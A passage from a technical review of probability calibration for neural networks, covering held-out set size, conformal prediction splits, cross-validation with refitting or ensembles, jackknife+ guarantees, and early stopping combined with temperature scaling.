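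These accuracies also give a rough learning curve. A tenfold increase in training images lowered the error from 60.4 to 15.9 percent. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, the exponent is

ln(60.4 / 15.9) / ln 10 = 0.58.

Suppose the two-class network would have an error of 5 percent if it trained on all of 50,000 labelled examples. Holding out n of them raises the error to

0.05 × (1 − n/50,000)^(−0.58).

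The next table converts this into log loss after a perfect correction and adds the cost of sampling error in T, which is 1/(2n).

| Held out | Test error | Extra loss from less training data | Extra loss from error in T | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.01% | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0052 |
| 500 | 5.03% | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 | 5.06% | 0.0017 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 |
| 5,000 | 5.32% | 0.0092 | 0.0001 | 0.0093 |
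| 25,000 | 7.47% | 0.0672 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0672 |

The total is lowest at about 540 examples, or 1 percent of the data, and anything from a few hundred to 1,000 is nearly as good. Even at 5,000, the extra loss is small compared with the 0.147 reduction from calibration, so holding out somewhat too much data does much less harm than skipping calibration.

For a calibrator with d parameters and N labelled examples in total, the same calculation gives a best calibration set of about

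2.4 × √(dN),

if the error is 5 percent in each case. With one temperature and a million examples, this is 2,400, or about a quarter of a percent. A calibrator with 20 parameters would need about 4.5 times as many. With only 1,000 labelled examples, the formula gives 77 for a single temperature. That is nearly 8 percent of the data, and yet the network would make only about four errors on it. Small datasets are where it is most attractive to use all the data through folds.

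The exponent is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from two groups of classes in a single training set, and the large classes probably drew predictions away from the small ones, which would make the curve look too steep. If the exponent were half as large, holding out data would harm training about half as much, and the best calibration set would be about 1.4 times as large. The calculation also assumes that one temperature can fully correct the network's miscalibration.

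Multicalibration needs far more held-out data than a single temperature, which fits Hansen and colleagues' finding that simple neural networks gained little from it.

### The optimal split for conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to produce a set of labels or a range of numbers, rather than a corrected probability. The set or range is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90 percent. In the split version, the practitioner trains a model on n₁ examples and measures the size of its errors on n₂ others. The method sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n₂ + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as q. The interval for a new input runs from the model's prediction minus q to the prediction plus q. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90 percent, q is the 90th smallest error.

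If the calibration examples and the new one come from the same distribution, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. If no two errors are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n₂ + 1), which puts it between 90 and 91 percent in the example. This guarantee still holds for a badly overfitted model, but the intervals become wide because the model makes large errors on the calibration set.

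A small calibration set is risky here too, because the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, coverage varies from one set to another around 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Researchers have often divided data equally between training and calibration. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, show that this 1:1 split generally doesn't give the shortest average prediction interval for regression. When the noise is symmetric, the extra length has two main parts. One is proportional to the model's squared estimation error, which falls like n₁^(−β), where n₁ is the number of training points. The other falls like 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of calibration points. They recommend keeping the two parts at the same order of magnitude, so the best ratio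 depends on β, which describes how fast the learning algorithm improves with data.

For linear regression, β is 1, so the training and calibration sets should grow in proportion. In simulations, equal sizes gave about the shortest intervals. Flexible methods learn more slowly, so they need a larger share of the data for training. For a kernel method that averages over nearby examples, with five input variables, the training size n₁ should grow like n₂^(9/4), where n₂ is the calibration size. For a neural network on the same problems, n₁ should grow roughly like n₂^(7/2), but this relies on an upper bound for the network's error rather than its exact rate.

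The rule gives only the growth rate. To find a split, Das and colleagues tried several splits on small subsets of the data and extrapolated to the full set. With 2,000 examples, this gave a training share of 91 percent for the kernel method and 93 percent for the network, close to the best shares in their simulations. They also applied the method to a concrete-strength dataset with 824 examples for training and calibration. The best training share for a small network was about 66 percent on subsets of 206 examples, and extrapolating to all 824 gave 88 percent.

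If the goal also includes keeping the length stable from one dataset to the next, more of the data should go to calibration. For linear regression, the training size n₁ should then grow only like the square root of the calibration size n₂.

These ratios don't transfer directly to calibrated probabilities. In conformal prediction, any split guarantees the average coverage, and the choice of split mainly affects interval length. With temperature scaling, a small calibration set makes the probabilities wrong. The amount of data needed for calibration also depends on the number of parameters being fitted, whereas a conformal interval uses a single value, q.

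The trade-off has the same form in both cases. The loss from limited training data falls slowly as n₁ grows, while the loss from limited calibration data falls like 1/n₂. The learning-curve calculation has this form and also favours a training share well above half for a deep network with a simple calibrator. The search on small subsets could also work for probabilities if the practitioner compared splits by log loss on further held-out examples, but Das and colleagues tested it only for the length of regression intervals.

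## Can cross-validation calibrate a network without giving up training data?

Cross-validation lets every labelled example serve for both training and calibration, but it requires training several networks instead of one. It has worked in the few direct tests, and is mainly worthwhile when labelled data are scarce and training takes little compute. Its weakness is that the calibrator is fitted to the outputs of different networks than the one it later corrects.

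### Refitting or keeping the fold networks

K-fold cross-validation trains K networks, each on all the folds but one, so every example gets a prediction from the network that didn't train on it. Even if all K networks fit their training labels perfectly, these out-of-fold predictions are wrong about as often as the networks' predictions on new inputs. A calibrator fitted to them can therefore learn how much to lower the networks' confidence.

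One way to finish is to refit, which means training one more network on all the data, applying the calibrator to it and discarding the fold networks. The other is to keep the K fold networks as an ensemble and average their probabilities for each new input.

Refitting goes back to John Platt's 1999 paper on support vector machines. A trained machine gives the training examples on its margin a score of exactly 1 or −1, which new examples rarely get, so training scores are an unrepresentative sample for fitting a calibrator. Platt instead used the three-part scheme described earlier and fitted one sigmoid curve to the pooled out-of-fold scores. The Python library scikit-learn adopted the refitting procedure to produce probabilities for its support vector machines.

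Scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* offers two ways to calibrate any classifier with cross-validation. By default, it keeps the models from all the folds as an ensemble, each with its own calibrator. With `ensemble=False`, it fits a single calibrator to the pooled out-of-fold predictions and applies it to a model trained on all the data.

According to the scikit-learn guide, the ensemble should be slightly more accurate, while the refitted model is smaller and faster to use. With 1,000 examples and five folds, the refitted model's single calibrator learns from all 1,000 predictions, but each of the ensemble's calibrators learns from only 200. If the networks are right 95 percent of the time, those 200 include about ten mistakes.

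Small classes can cause problems in the ensemble. If a class is missing from one fold model's training data, that model gives the class a probability of zero, which lowers the average. If the class is missing from the held-out fold, the class's calibrator has no positive examples to learn from. Near-duplicates, such as several scans of one patient, must also stay in the same fold, for the same reason that a calibration set must not contain near-copies of training examples.

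### A calibrator fitted to other networks

Refitting assumes that the final network makes mistakes at the same rate as the fold networks and scales its logits the same way. Neither assumption is exactly true. The final network trains on more data, so it should make fewer mistakes.

Suppose that five fold networks, each trained on 80 percent of the data, are wrong on 6 percent of new inputs, and that the final network is wrong on 5 percent. All of them give every prediction a confidence of 0.999, which is a logit gap of 6.91. The out-of-fold predictions are right 94 percent of the time, so temperature scaling lowers the confidence to 0.94. This corresponds to a gap of 2.75 and gives

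T = 6.91 / 2.75 = 2.51.

With this temperature, the final network has a confidence of 0.94 and is right 95 percent of the time. It is underconfident by one percentage point, whereas before the correction it was overconfident by 4.9 points. Its log loss is 0.0009 above the best possible value. Using more folds shrinks the error further, because each fold network then trains on nearly all the data.

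A difference in logit scale can do much more harm. In the next table, T stays at 2.51 and the final network's accuracy stays at 95 percent, but its confidence before correction varies.

| Confidence before correction | Logit gap | Confidence after correction | Remaining error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.862 | 8.8 too low |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.940 | 1.0 too low |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.975 | 2.5 too high |
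| 0.99999 | 11.51 | 0.990 | 4.0 too high |

In the top row, the correction makes calibration worse, since the network was overconfident by only four points. Such differences in scale are plausible in networks that have fitted all their training labels, because the training loss then barely constrains the size of the logits, which depends on when training stops. In a ten-layer homogeneous network, weights that are 3 percent larger produce logits that are about a third larger, which corresponds to the step from 0.999 to 0.9999 in the table.

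The final network can't follow quite the same training schedule as the fold networks either. If it trains on 50,000 images instead of 40,000 for the same number of epochs, it gets 25 percent more weight updates. If it gets the same number of updates, it trains on each image 20 percent fewer times.

A practitioner can detect a change of scale by comparing the final network's average confidence on new, unlabelled inputs with the fold networks' average confidence on their held-out folds. If the two differ greatly, the fitted temperature may not suit the final network.

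Whether refitting is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. The previous section's learning curve gives the loss from holding out a calibration set of the best size for fitting one temperature. The table compares this with the loss from five-fold cross-validation and refitting. Both losses assume that a network trained on all the data is wrong 5 percent of the time. Each figure is the log loss above what that network would have if it were perfectly calibrated.

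| Labelled examples | Best single split | Five folds and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0135 | 0.0014 |
| 50,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |

With 1,000 examples, cross-validation removes about nine tenths of the loss from holding out data. With 50,000, it lowers the loss by 0.001 and requires five times as much training. These figures assume that the fold networks and the final network have the same logit scale. If the final network's logits are a third larger, the mismatch adds 0.010 to the loss, which more than cancels the benefit at 50,000 examples and cancels most of it at 1,000.

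### Why averaging the fold networks changes their calibration

The ensemble avoids this mismatch because each calibrator corrects the network whose predictions it was fitted to. But averaging the predictions of calibrated networks usually makes the ensemble underconfident. The top probability of an average can never exceed the average of the top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the networks disagree about the top class. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the ensemble's average confidence is at most the average accuracy of its members, while its own accuracy is usually higher.

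Take the five fold networks from the example, each corrected to a confidence of 0.94. Suppose that all five are wrong on 4 percent of inputs, and that exactly one is wrong on another 10 percent, 2 percent for each network. Each network is then wrong 6 percent of the time, as before. The ensemble is wrong only on the 4 percent, because the other four networks outvote a single mistaken one. On the inputs where they disagree, its confidence is

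(4 × 0.94 + 0.06) / 5 = 0.764.

Its average confidence over all inputs is 0.922 and its accuracy is 96 percent, so it is underconfident by almost four points.

The scikit-learn guide describes the same effect in random forests, which average many decision trees. For the average to reach 0, every tree must predict 0, so any noise in the trees moves the average away from the extremes. The guide still says the ensemble of calibrated models should be well calibrated, which is reasonable when the fold models rarely disagree.

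This underconfidence does limited damage. The log loss of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average log loss of the members, because the negative logarithm is convex. In the example, the ensemble's loss is 0.193, compared with 0.227 for each calibrated fold network.

Calibrating the ensemble is harder than calibrating its members. With five folds, four of the five networks have trained on any given labelled example, so no example is new to the ensemble. Labels the networks had memorised would distort a temperature fitted to the ensemble's predictions on these examples. A few hundred held-out examples would solve the problem, but cross-validation was used to avoid holding any out.

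### Lucena's experiment on CIFAR-10

In *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, Lucena (2018) tested refitting on a deep network. He used spline calibration, one of the methods in the CalArena benchmark, which fits one smooth curve per class. Before fitting, the method stretches the probability scale near 0 and 1, because most of an overconfident network's predictions fall there and a smooth curve can't change quickly enough to separate them.

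The experiment used a small convolutional network and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For the ordinary hold-out, Lucena trained the network on 40,000 images for 800 epochs and fitted the calibrator on the other 10,000. For the cross-validated version, Lucena trained five networks on 40,000 images each, for 400 epochs, and collected each network's predictions for the 10,000 images left out of its training. Lucena then fitted the calibrator on all 50,000 predictions and applied it to a network trained on all 50,000 images.

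The table gives the test results after 800 epochs. Clipping, a cruder remedy popular in machine learning competitions, raises any class probability below a fixed minimum to that minimum. Lucena tried four minimums and reported the best.

| | Hold-out | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the final network | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Log loss, uncorrected | 0.4361 | 0.3704 |
| Log loss, clipped | 0.4150 | 0.3586 |
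| Log loss, calibrated | 0.3633 | 0.3286 |
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 87.64% | 88.86% |
| Accuracy, calibrated | 87.88% | 89.04% |

Cross-validation gave the better result on every measure, and the calibrator clearly helped a network it had not been fitted to. A network trained on 40,000 images and calibrated on the held-out fifth of the data also had a slightly lower log loss than an uncalibrated one trained on all 50,000, though its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. So if cross-validation takes too much compute, holding out data can still give better probabilities than no calibration.

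The calibrator lowered the log loss by 0.073 in the hold-out version and by 0.042 in the cross-validated one. Part of the difference must come from the cross-validated version's final network needing less correction, since it trained on more data. The cross-validated calibrator may also have corrected too little. It learned from fold networks that stopped after 400 epochs, and if logits kept growing between epochs 400 and 800, those networks were less overconfident than the final one. Fitting a second calibrator to the final network on fresh images would have separated the two explanations.

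The comparison also overstates the benefit of cross-validation, because 10,000 images is a very large calibration set. The uncorrected error fell from 12.36 to 11.14 percent when the training set grew by a quarter, which implies a learning-curve exponent of about 0.47, close to the 0.58 estimated earlier for CIFAR-100. On that curve, holding out only 1,000 images would have given an error of about 11.25 percent, almost as good as training on everything. A set of 1,000 images is enough for temperature scaling, though perhaps not for fitting ten separate calibration curves. Lucena also reports single figures with no spread over repeated runs, and the network is far smaller and less accurate than current image classifiers.

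### The out-of-fold predictions in CalArena

Tabular data provide much more evidence, though it is less direct. Of the 1,791 experiments in the CalArena benchmark of Berta and colleagues, 1,750 use tables, and 1,352 of those take their predictions from a public collection called TabRepo. CalArena fits its calibrators to the collection's stored validation predictions. To produce these, Salinas and Erickson (2023, *TabRepo*) trained eight copies of each model, each on seven eighths of the training data, and stored each copy's predictions for the remaining eighth. These predictions are out-of-fold, so most of CalArena, the largest test of calibrators, tests cross-validated calibration.

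However, the arrangement matches neither of scikit-learn's modes. Salinas and Erickson averaged the probabilities of all eight copies for the test data, so CalArena fits a calibrator to the predictions of single models and applies it to an ensemble. If averaging has already lowered the confidence, this calibrator will lower it too far.

This may be one reason calibration helped so little on these tables and so much more in the vision experiments, where the same network makes both the calibration and test predictions. But the vision networks were probably more overconfident to begin with, and only two of the eight kinds of model taken from TabRepo are neural networks.

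The other 398 tabular experiments use predictions from TabArena, a benchmark of newer models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) also used eight folds and kept the ensemble for models trained on each table. For tabular foundation models, which read the labelled rows as context instead of training on them, it supplied all the rows at once, which amounts to refitting. If the later version of TabArena behind CalArena kept this protocol, these 398 experiments include both ensembles and refitted models. Refitting should be fairly safe for foundation models, because no training run enlarges their logits.

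The tabular benchmarks strongly support using all the data to improve accuracy. When Erickson and colleagues replaced cross-validation with a single hold-out split, every model did much worse. Part of cross-validation's advantage probably comes from averaging the fold models as well as from the extra training data, because models with built-in ensembling rose in the ranking when only one split was used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a later tabular benchmark, also averages its fold models instead of refitting. An earlier study by Zabërgja and colleagues reported gains from refitting, but *Beyond IID* points out that that study compared refitting with a single model trained on only 70 percent of the data.

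Refitting on all the labelled data has another drawback for networks that use early stopping, because it leaves no data for deciding when to stop. *Beyond IID* notes that the number of training iterations then has to come from the cross-validation runs. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, avoids the problem by refitting only models that don't need validation data during training, such as random forests and foundation models. Its neural networks and boosted trees keep their validation set throughout. A guessed stopping point is riskier for calibration than for accuracy, because a network's confidence can keep rising long after its accuracy has levelled off.

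### What jackknife+ and CV+ guarantee

The mismatch between fold models and a final model also arises in conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set the width of an interval around its predictions. Theory in that field shows exactly what cross-validation can and can't guarantee.

A prediction interval based on training errors fails for the same reason as a calibrator fitted to training data. If a regression network fits every training value exactly, its training errors are all zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. For a quantity such as a house price, this interval almost never contains the true value.

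The jackknife, a much older method, uses leave-one-out errors instead, which makes it a form of refitting with as many folds as examples. For each example i, the practitioner trains a model f₋ᵢ on all the other examples and records its error Rᵢ on i. The interval is the prediction of a final model, trained on all n examples, plus or minus the (1 − α) quantile of these errors.

The jackknife usually works, but Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) that it has no coverage guarantee. As *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains, the final model's errors aren't quite comparable with the leave-one-out errors because it has trained on one more example. Barber and colleagues constructed a learning algorithm that is always less accurate with n examples than with n − 1, and for which the interval never contains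 the true value. That algorithm is artificial, but least-squares regression also has extremely poor coverage when the number of examples is close to the number of input dimensions. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, removing a single example can change the fitted model drastically.

The jackknife+ repairs this by never using the final model. It combines each leave-one-out model's prediction for the new input x with that model's own error:

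lower end = the α quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ over all i,

upper end = the (1 − α) quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ over all i.

If the leave-one-out models agree about x, the interval is nearly the same as the jackknife's. If they disagree, it is usually wider. Barber and colleagues proved that it contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, for any data distribution and for any algorithm that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. CV+ does the same with K folds and K models. Its guarantee is lower by at most

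2(1 − 1/K) / (n/K + 1).

With 1,000 examples, five folds and a target of 90 percent, this term is 0.008, so the guaranteed coverage is 79.2 percent.

The table compares the methods at a 90 percent target. The jackknife-minmax interval runs from the lowest leave-one-out prediction to the highest, extended by the usual margin on each side.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage | Usual coverage |
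|---|---|---|---|
| Training errors | 1 | none | below 90% |
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | about 90% |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | none | about 90%, less if unstable |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | about 90% |
| CV+ | K | just under 80% | 90% or a little more |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 90% | above 90% |

Barber and colleagues constructed a case in which the jackknife+ covers little more than 80 percent when the target is 90 percent, so 90 percent coverage cannot be guaranteed. In practice, coverage is typically close to the target, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports the same for CV+. Split conformal prediction has the stronger guarantee but leaves less data for training.

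Barber and colleagues also identified a condition under which leave-one-out errors are enough. An algorithm is stable out of sample if removing one training example changes its prediction for a new input by more than ε with probability at most ν. Widening the jackknife interval by ε on each side then gives a coverage of at least

1 − α − 2√ν.

In-sample stability means that removing an example from the training set barely changes the model's prediction for that example. Intervals based on training errors require this as well as out-of-sample stability. Heavy overfitting destroys in-sample stability but can leave out-of-sample stability intact.

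The simplest example is a model that predicts the value of the nearest training example. It fits its training data perfectly because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. But removing one of 10,000 training examples changes the prediction for a new input only if that example was the nearest, a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ε = 0 and ν = 0.0001, the jackknife covers at least 88 percent of new values when the target is 90 percent. Cross-validation can therefore work for a model that fits its training data perfectly, provided that models trained on slightly different data make similar predictions for new inputs.

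These theorems concern intervals for numbers and don't prove that a classifier's corrected probabilities are calibrated. But refitting a classifier requires more of the same kind of stability, because removing a fifth of the data is a larger change than removing one example, and the fitted temperature is sensitive to the scale of the logits as well as the predicted class.

### The cost of extra training runs

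Training K fold networks, each on (K − 1)/K of the data for the usual number of epochs, takes as much computation as K − 1 ordinary training runs, and refitting adds one more. Five-fold cross-validation with refitting therefore takes five times as much computation as ordinary training, which matches Lucena's estimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the fold networks together took only about twice as much computation as the final network, because they trained for half as long. Keeping the fold networks as an ensemble avoids the refitting run, but every later prediction then requires all K networks. The TabArena experiments, which used eight folds and searched many settings, involved training about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time.

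Leave-one-out is out of the question for deep networks without a shortcut, since 50,000 examples would require 50,000 training runs. For linear regression and some related methods, there is an exact one. The leave-one-out error of example i is

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),

where yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the ordinary training error and hᵢ measures how strongly the example's own label pulls the prediction towards itself. If hᵢ is 0.9, the leave-one-out error is ten times the training error. For a model that fits every label, the training error is 0 and hᵢ is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Kernel ridge regression still has a usable limit as its penalty shrinks to zero.

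The usual approximation for other models takes one step from the trained weights w towards the weights that training would have reached without example i:

w₋ᵢ ≈ w + H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on all the other examples. The approximation works poorly for overfitted networks trained to near-zero loss, which are the ones that most need it. At a confidence of 0.999, both the gradient and the curvature of the log loss are close to zero, so the step is a ratio of two tiny quantities. Practitioners usually add a constant to H to stabilise the calculation, but then the step is nearly zero and the "leave-one-out" prediction is almost the same as the training prediction.

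Ensembles allow a more reliable shortcut. If each network trains on a random sample of n examples drawn with replacement, each example is missing from about 37 percent of the samples. With 20 networks, about seven will have trained without a given example, and their average prediction for it can be used for calibration. "Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap" uses this idea for prediction intervals, which require no further training runs if the ensemble was going to be built anyway. Calibrating this way would also reduce the underconfidence from averaging, because the calibrator would be fitted to averages of about seven networks instead of to single ones. However, each network trains on only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

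A version of refitting that takes less compute trains just two networks. The practitioner holds out 1,000 examples, trains a network on the rest, fits T on them, and then trains a second network on all the data and applies the same T. With 50,000 examples, however, the second network's error would be only about 0.06 percentage points lower, and T would have been fitted to the first network, so it is usually better to keep the first network.

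Cross-validation is therefore ruled out for pre-training large models, where even one extra run takes too much compute. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose training the network and calibrator jointly, which needs only one run once the learning rates are chosen, but they used held-out labels to choose them. Cross-validation is better suited to fine-tuning. Some of the language models described earlier became severely overconfident after fine-tuning on about 1,100 questions. With a dataset that small, five extra runs take little compute, and holding out questions would be a significant loss of training data. All the runs would also start from the same pre-trained weights, which should make their logits more alike than those of networks trained from scratch.

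Cross-validation takes little extra computation when only the calibrator needs it. In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) apply an ordinary calibrator to a frozen network, then adjust its output towards the label frequencies among the most similar calibration examples. Because fitting both steps to the same examples overfits the calibration set, they split the set into folds and train the second step on first-step outputs for examples that the first step was not fitted to. They report that this can work better than dividing the calibration set between the two steps. For new inputs, they refit the first step on the whole set, so its outputs don't exactly match those the second step learned from, but a calibrator with few parameters changes little when it gains one more fold of data.

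## Can one held-out set serve for early stopping, calibration and the final test?

One held-out set can usually serve for both early stopping and temperature scaling if it has at least a thousand examples. This works best when training stops at the epoch with the lowest validation loss measured after temperature scaling rather than before it. The final test needs examples that were used for neither purpose, because a calibrator looks better than it is on the examples used to fit it. If only one set is available, it can be split in half, with each half serving in turn as the test set while the other is used for early stopping and temperature scaling.

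### Why the chosen epoch looks better than it is

Choosing a network by its score on a validation set biases that score upward, even if the network never trained on the set. Suppose a training run saves 50 checkpoints, copies of the network from different epochs, and each is right on 95 percent of new inputs. With 1,000 validation examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be 1.55 points too high on average. Temperature scaling on the same examples would then leave the chosen network overconfident by 1.55 points.

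But checkpoints from one run make mostly the same mistakes, and chance errors that shift all their measured accuracies equally don't affect which one is selected. If the measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.9, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9) and falls to 0.49 points, which is less than the ordinary sampling error in the fitted confidence. The table gives the bias in percentage points for other numbers of candidates.

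| Candidates | Independent, 1,000 examples | Correlation 0.9, 1,000 examples | Correlation 0.9, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.65 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The bias grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the bias with 10,000 candidates is less than twice the bias with 50. These figures assume that all the candidates are equally good. When some really are better, luck accounts for less of the winner's score.

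Extra parameters bias the calibration loss more than extra candidates do. As described earlier, fitting d parameters to n examples leaves the loss on new data about d/(2n) above the best possible value. The loss on the calibration set is about as far below that value, so it is too low by roughly d/n. With 1,000 examples, this gap is 0.001 for temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, and 0.2 for vector scaling with 100 classes, which fits 200.

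Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, tested how reusing held-out data affects the coverage of conformal prediction sets with a 90 percent target. They adjusted the outputs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in several ways and then set the cut-off for the prediction sets, using either the same 1,000 images for both steps or separate images. Reusing the images barely changed coverage for temperature scaling and most of the other methods, but noticeably worsened it for vector scaling and for a method that fine-tunes a layer of the network.

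On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues froze up to 40 percent of the vector-scaling parameters. The harm was more than 50 percent greater with none frozen than with 40 percent frozen. The harm fell by about half when the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images.

They also proved that the coverage error is at most a small rounding term plus the expected value of

the largest | share of calibration scores below t − true share below t |,

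where the maximum runs over every cut-off t and every parameter setting the method might have chosen. A larger choice of settings makes an extreme discrepancy more likely. The bound is pessimistic, since it assumes that tuning always lands on the worst setting. For 50 settings and 1,000 examples, a standard inequality limits this term only to about 0.05, far more than the measured effect of tuning a temperature. *C-Adapter* (2024), which introduces a method for making prediction sets smaller, likewise reports no noticeable loss of coverage from using the whole calibration set for early stopping.

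### Calibration and refinement improve at different times

Early stopping normally keeps the epoch with the lowest validation loss. That loss is the sum of the calibration error, which a calibrator can remove later, and the refinement error, which it can't. Berta and colleagues (2025) found that the two errors usually reach their minima at different epochs, so the epoch kept is a compromise that minimizes neither.

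An invented run of the two-class network shows how this happens. At each epoch, the network has a single level of confidence.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confidence | Validation loss | Calibration error | Loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.97 | 0.274 | 0.020 | 0.254 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.999 | 0.346 | 0.147 | 0.199 |

The usual rule picks the network from epoch 50, which is neither the best calibrated nor the most accurate of the three. Its loss after calibration is 0.254. The network from epoch 100 has the highest loss before calibration, but its loss afterward is 0.199.

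Berta and colleagues therefore recommend the following procedure:

1. After every epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation loss with that temperature.
2. Keep the epoch at which this loss is lowest.
3. Use the temperature from that epoch as the final calibrator.

The loss after temperature scaling estimates the refinement error, and in the Gaussian model described earlier the estimate is exact given enough data. A more flexible calibrator could detect more kinds of miscalibration, but it would overfit the validation set more easily and make the comparison between epochs less reliable. Overfitting a single temperature lowers every epoch's loss by a similar small amount, so it hardly affects how the epochs rank.

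The extra work is small because each fit takes only about 30 steps of interval halving on stored logits. The only dangerous case is an epoch with no validation errors, where the fitted temperature tends to zero. Berta and colleagues keep every class's probability above zero by mixing the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution, given a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n validation examples. With two classes and 1,000 examples, this caps confidence at 0.9995.

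Calibration doesn't always deteriorate first. Berta and colleagues also analysed logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where they chose the strength of the penalty instead of the epoch. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error was nearly always lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error was, similar to the pattern in image classifiers. When only a few features were informative, the order could reverse. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2 percent in one typical example and by up to 25 percent where the two minima were far apart.

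### How much the new stopping rule gains

To test the rule on images, Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, a network with fewer but wider layers, for 300 epochs on each of three datasets. They held out 10 percent of the training data and used it both to choose the epoch and to fit the final temperature. The table gives the log loss on separate test images after temperature scaling, averaged over ten runs, for three ways of choosing the epoch.

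| Dataset | Network | Lowest validation loss | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

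The new rule lowered the log loss by about 3 percent on CIFAR-100, well outside the uncertainty of the averages, and by 2 to 4 percent on CIFAR-10. It made no clear difference on SVHN. Every column includes temperature scaling, so these gains are in addition to its effect. They are modest but take almost no extra work. The ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 94.6 to 95.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely changed, and the ECE fell from about 0.02 to 0.016 for both networks.

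Stopping at the highest accuracy came close on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the usual rule on SVHN. Accuracy measures only whether the class with the highest probability is correct. The size of the gain also depends on how the network is trained. Berta and colleagues observed that the learning-rate schedule and the amount of regularization change how calibration error develops.

Their tabular experiments relied more heavily on the validation set, using the same one to choose the hyperparameter settings, choose the epoch and fit the temperature. They trained boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trying 30 random settings for each model. The simpler network trained for 256 epochs, which gave 7,680 combinations of setting and epoch to choose from.

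On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by the loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss than choosing by the ordinary loss. Fitting the temperature on four fifths of the validation set and scoring it on the rest, in rotation, did no better. Fitting and scoring a single temperature on the same examples was therefore harmless here.

On smaller datasets the results were noisy, with large gains and large losses. The advantage became visible at about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. Berta and colleagues warn that the rule can be more sensitive to overfitting when the validation set is small. In that case, they suggest cross-validation, ensembles or calibrators with penalties.

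These experiments used the same validation set for early stopping and final calibration under every stopping rule. The results show which rule works best when one set serves both purposes, but not how much a separate calibration set would have helped.

### Noisy labels and language models

A year earlier, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had chosen epochs in a similar way and found the largest gains on data with wrong labels. They corrected trained networks by averaging the weights from all epochs up to the chosen one, averaging the outputs of eight training runs, and applying temperature scaling. They chose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after these corrections, instead of using each network's validation loss before them, as is usual.

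They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images with several sets of human labels, and kept the same kind of label errors in the validation and test sets. Both loss columns below include all three corrections, so they differ only in the choice of epoch. The epochs for the usual rule are averages over eight runs.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Epoch, usual rule | Epoch, after corrections | Test loss, usual rule | Test loss, after corrections |
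|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90 | 100 | 0.234 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 10 | 53 | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 8 | 31 | 0.916 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 8 | 25 | 1.437 | 1.399 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 93 | 75 | 1.065 | 1.063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 7 | 27 | 2.129 | 1.994 |

With clean labels, the choice of rule made almost no difference. When 17 percent of the labels were wrong, the single networks had a higher average test loss at epoch 31 (1.19) than at epoch 8 (1.01), but the corrected ensemble was better at epoch 31.

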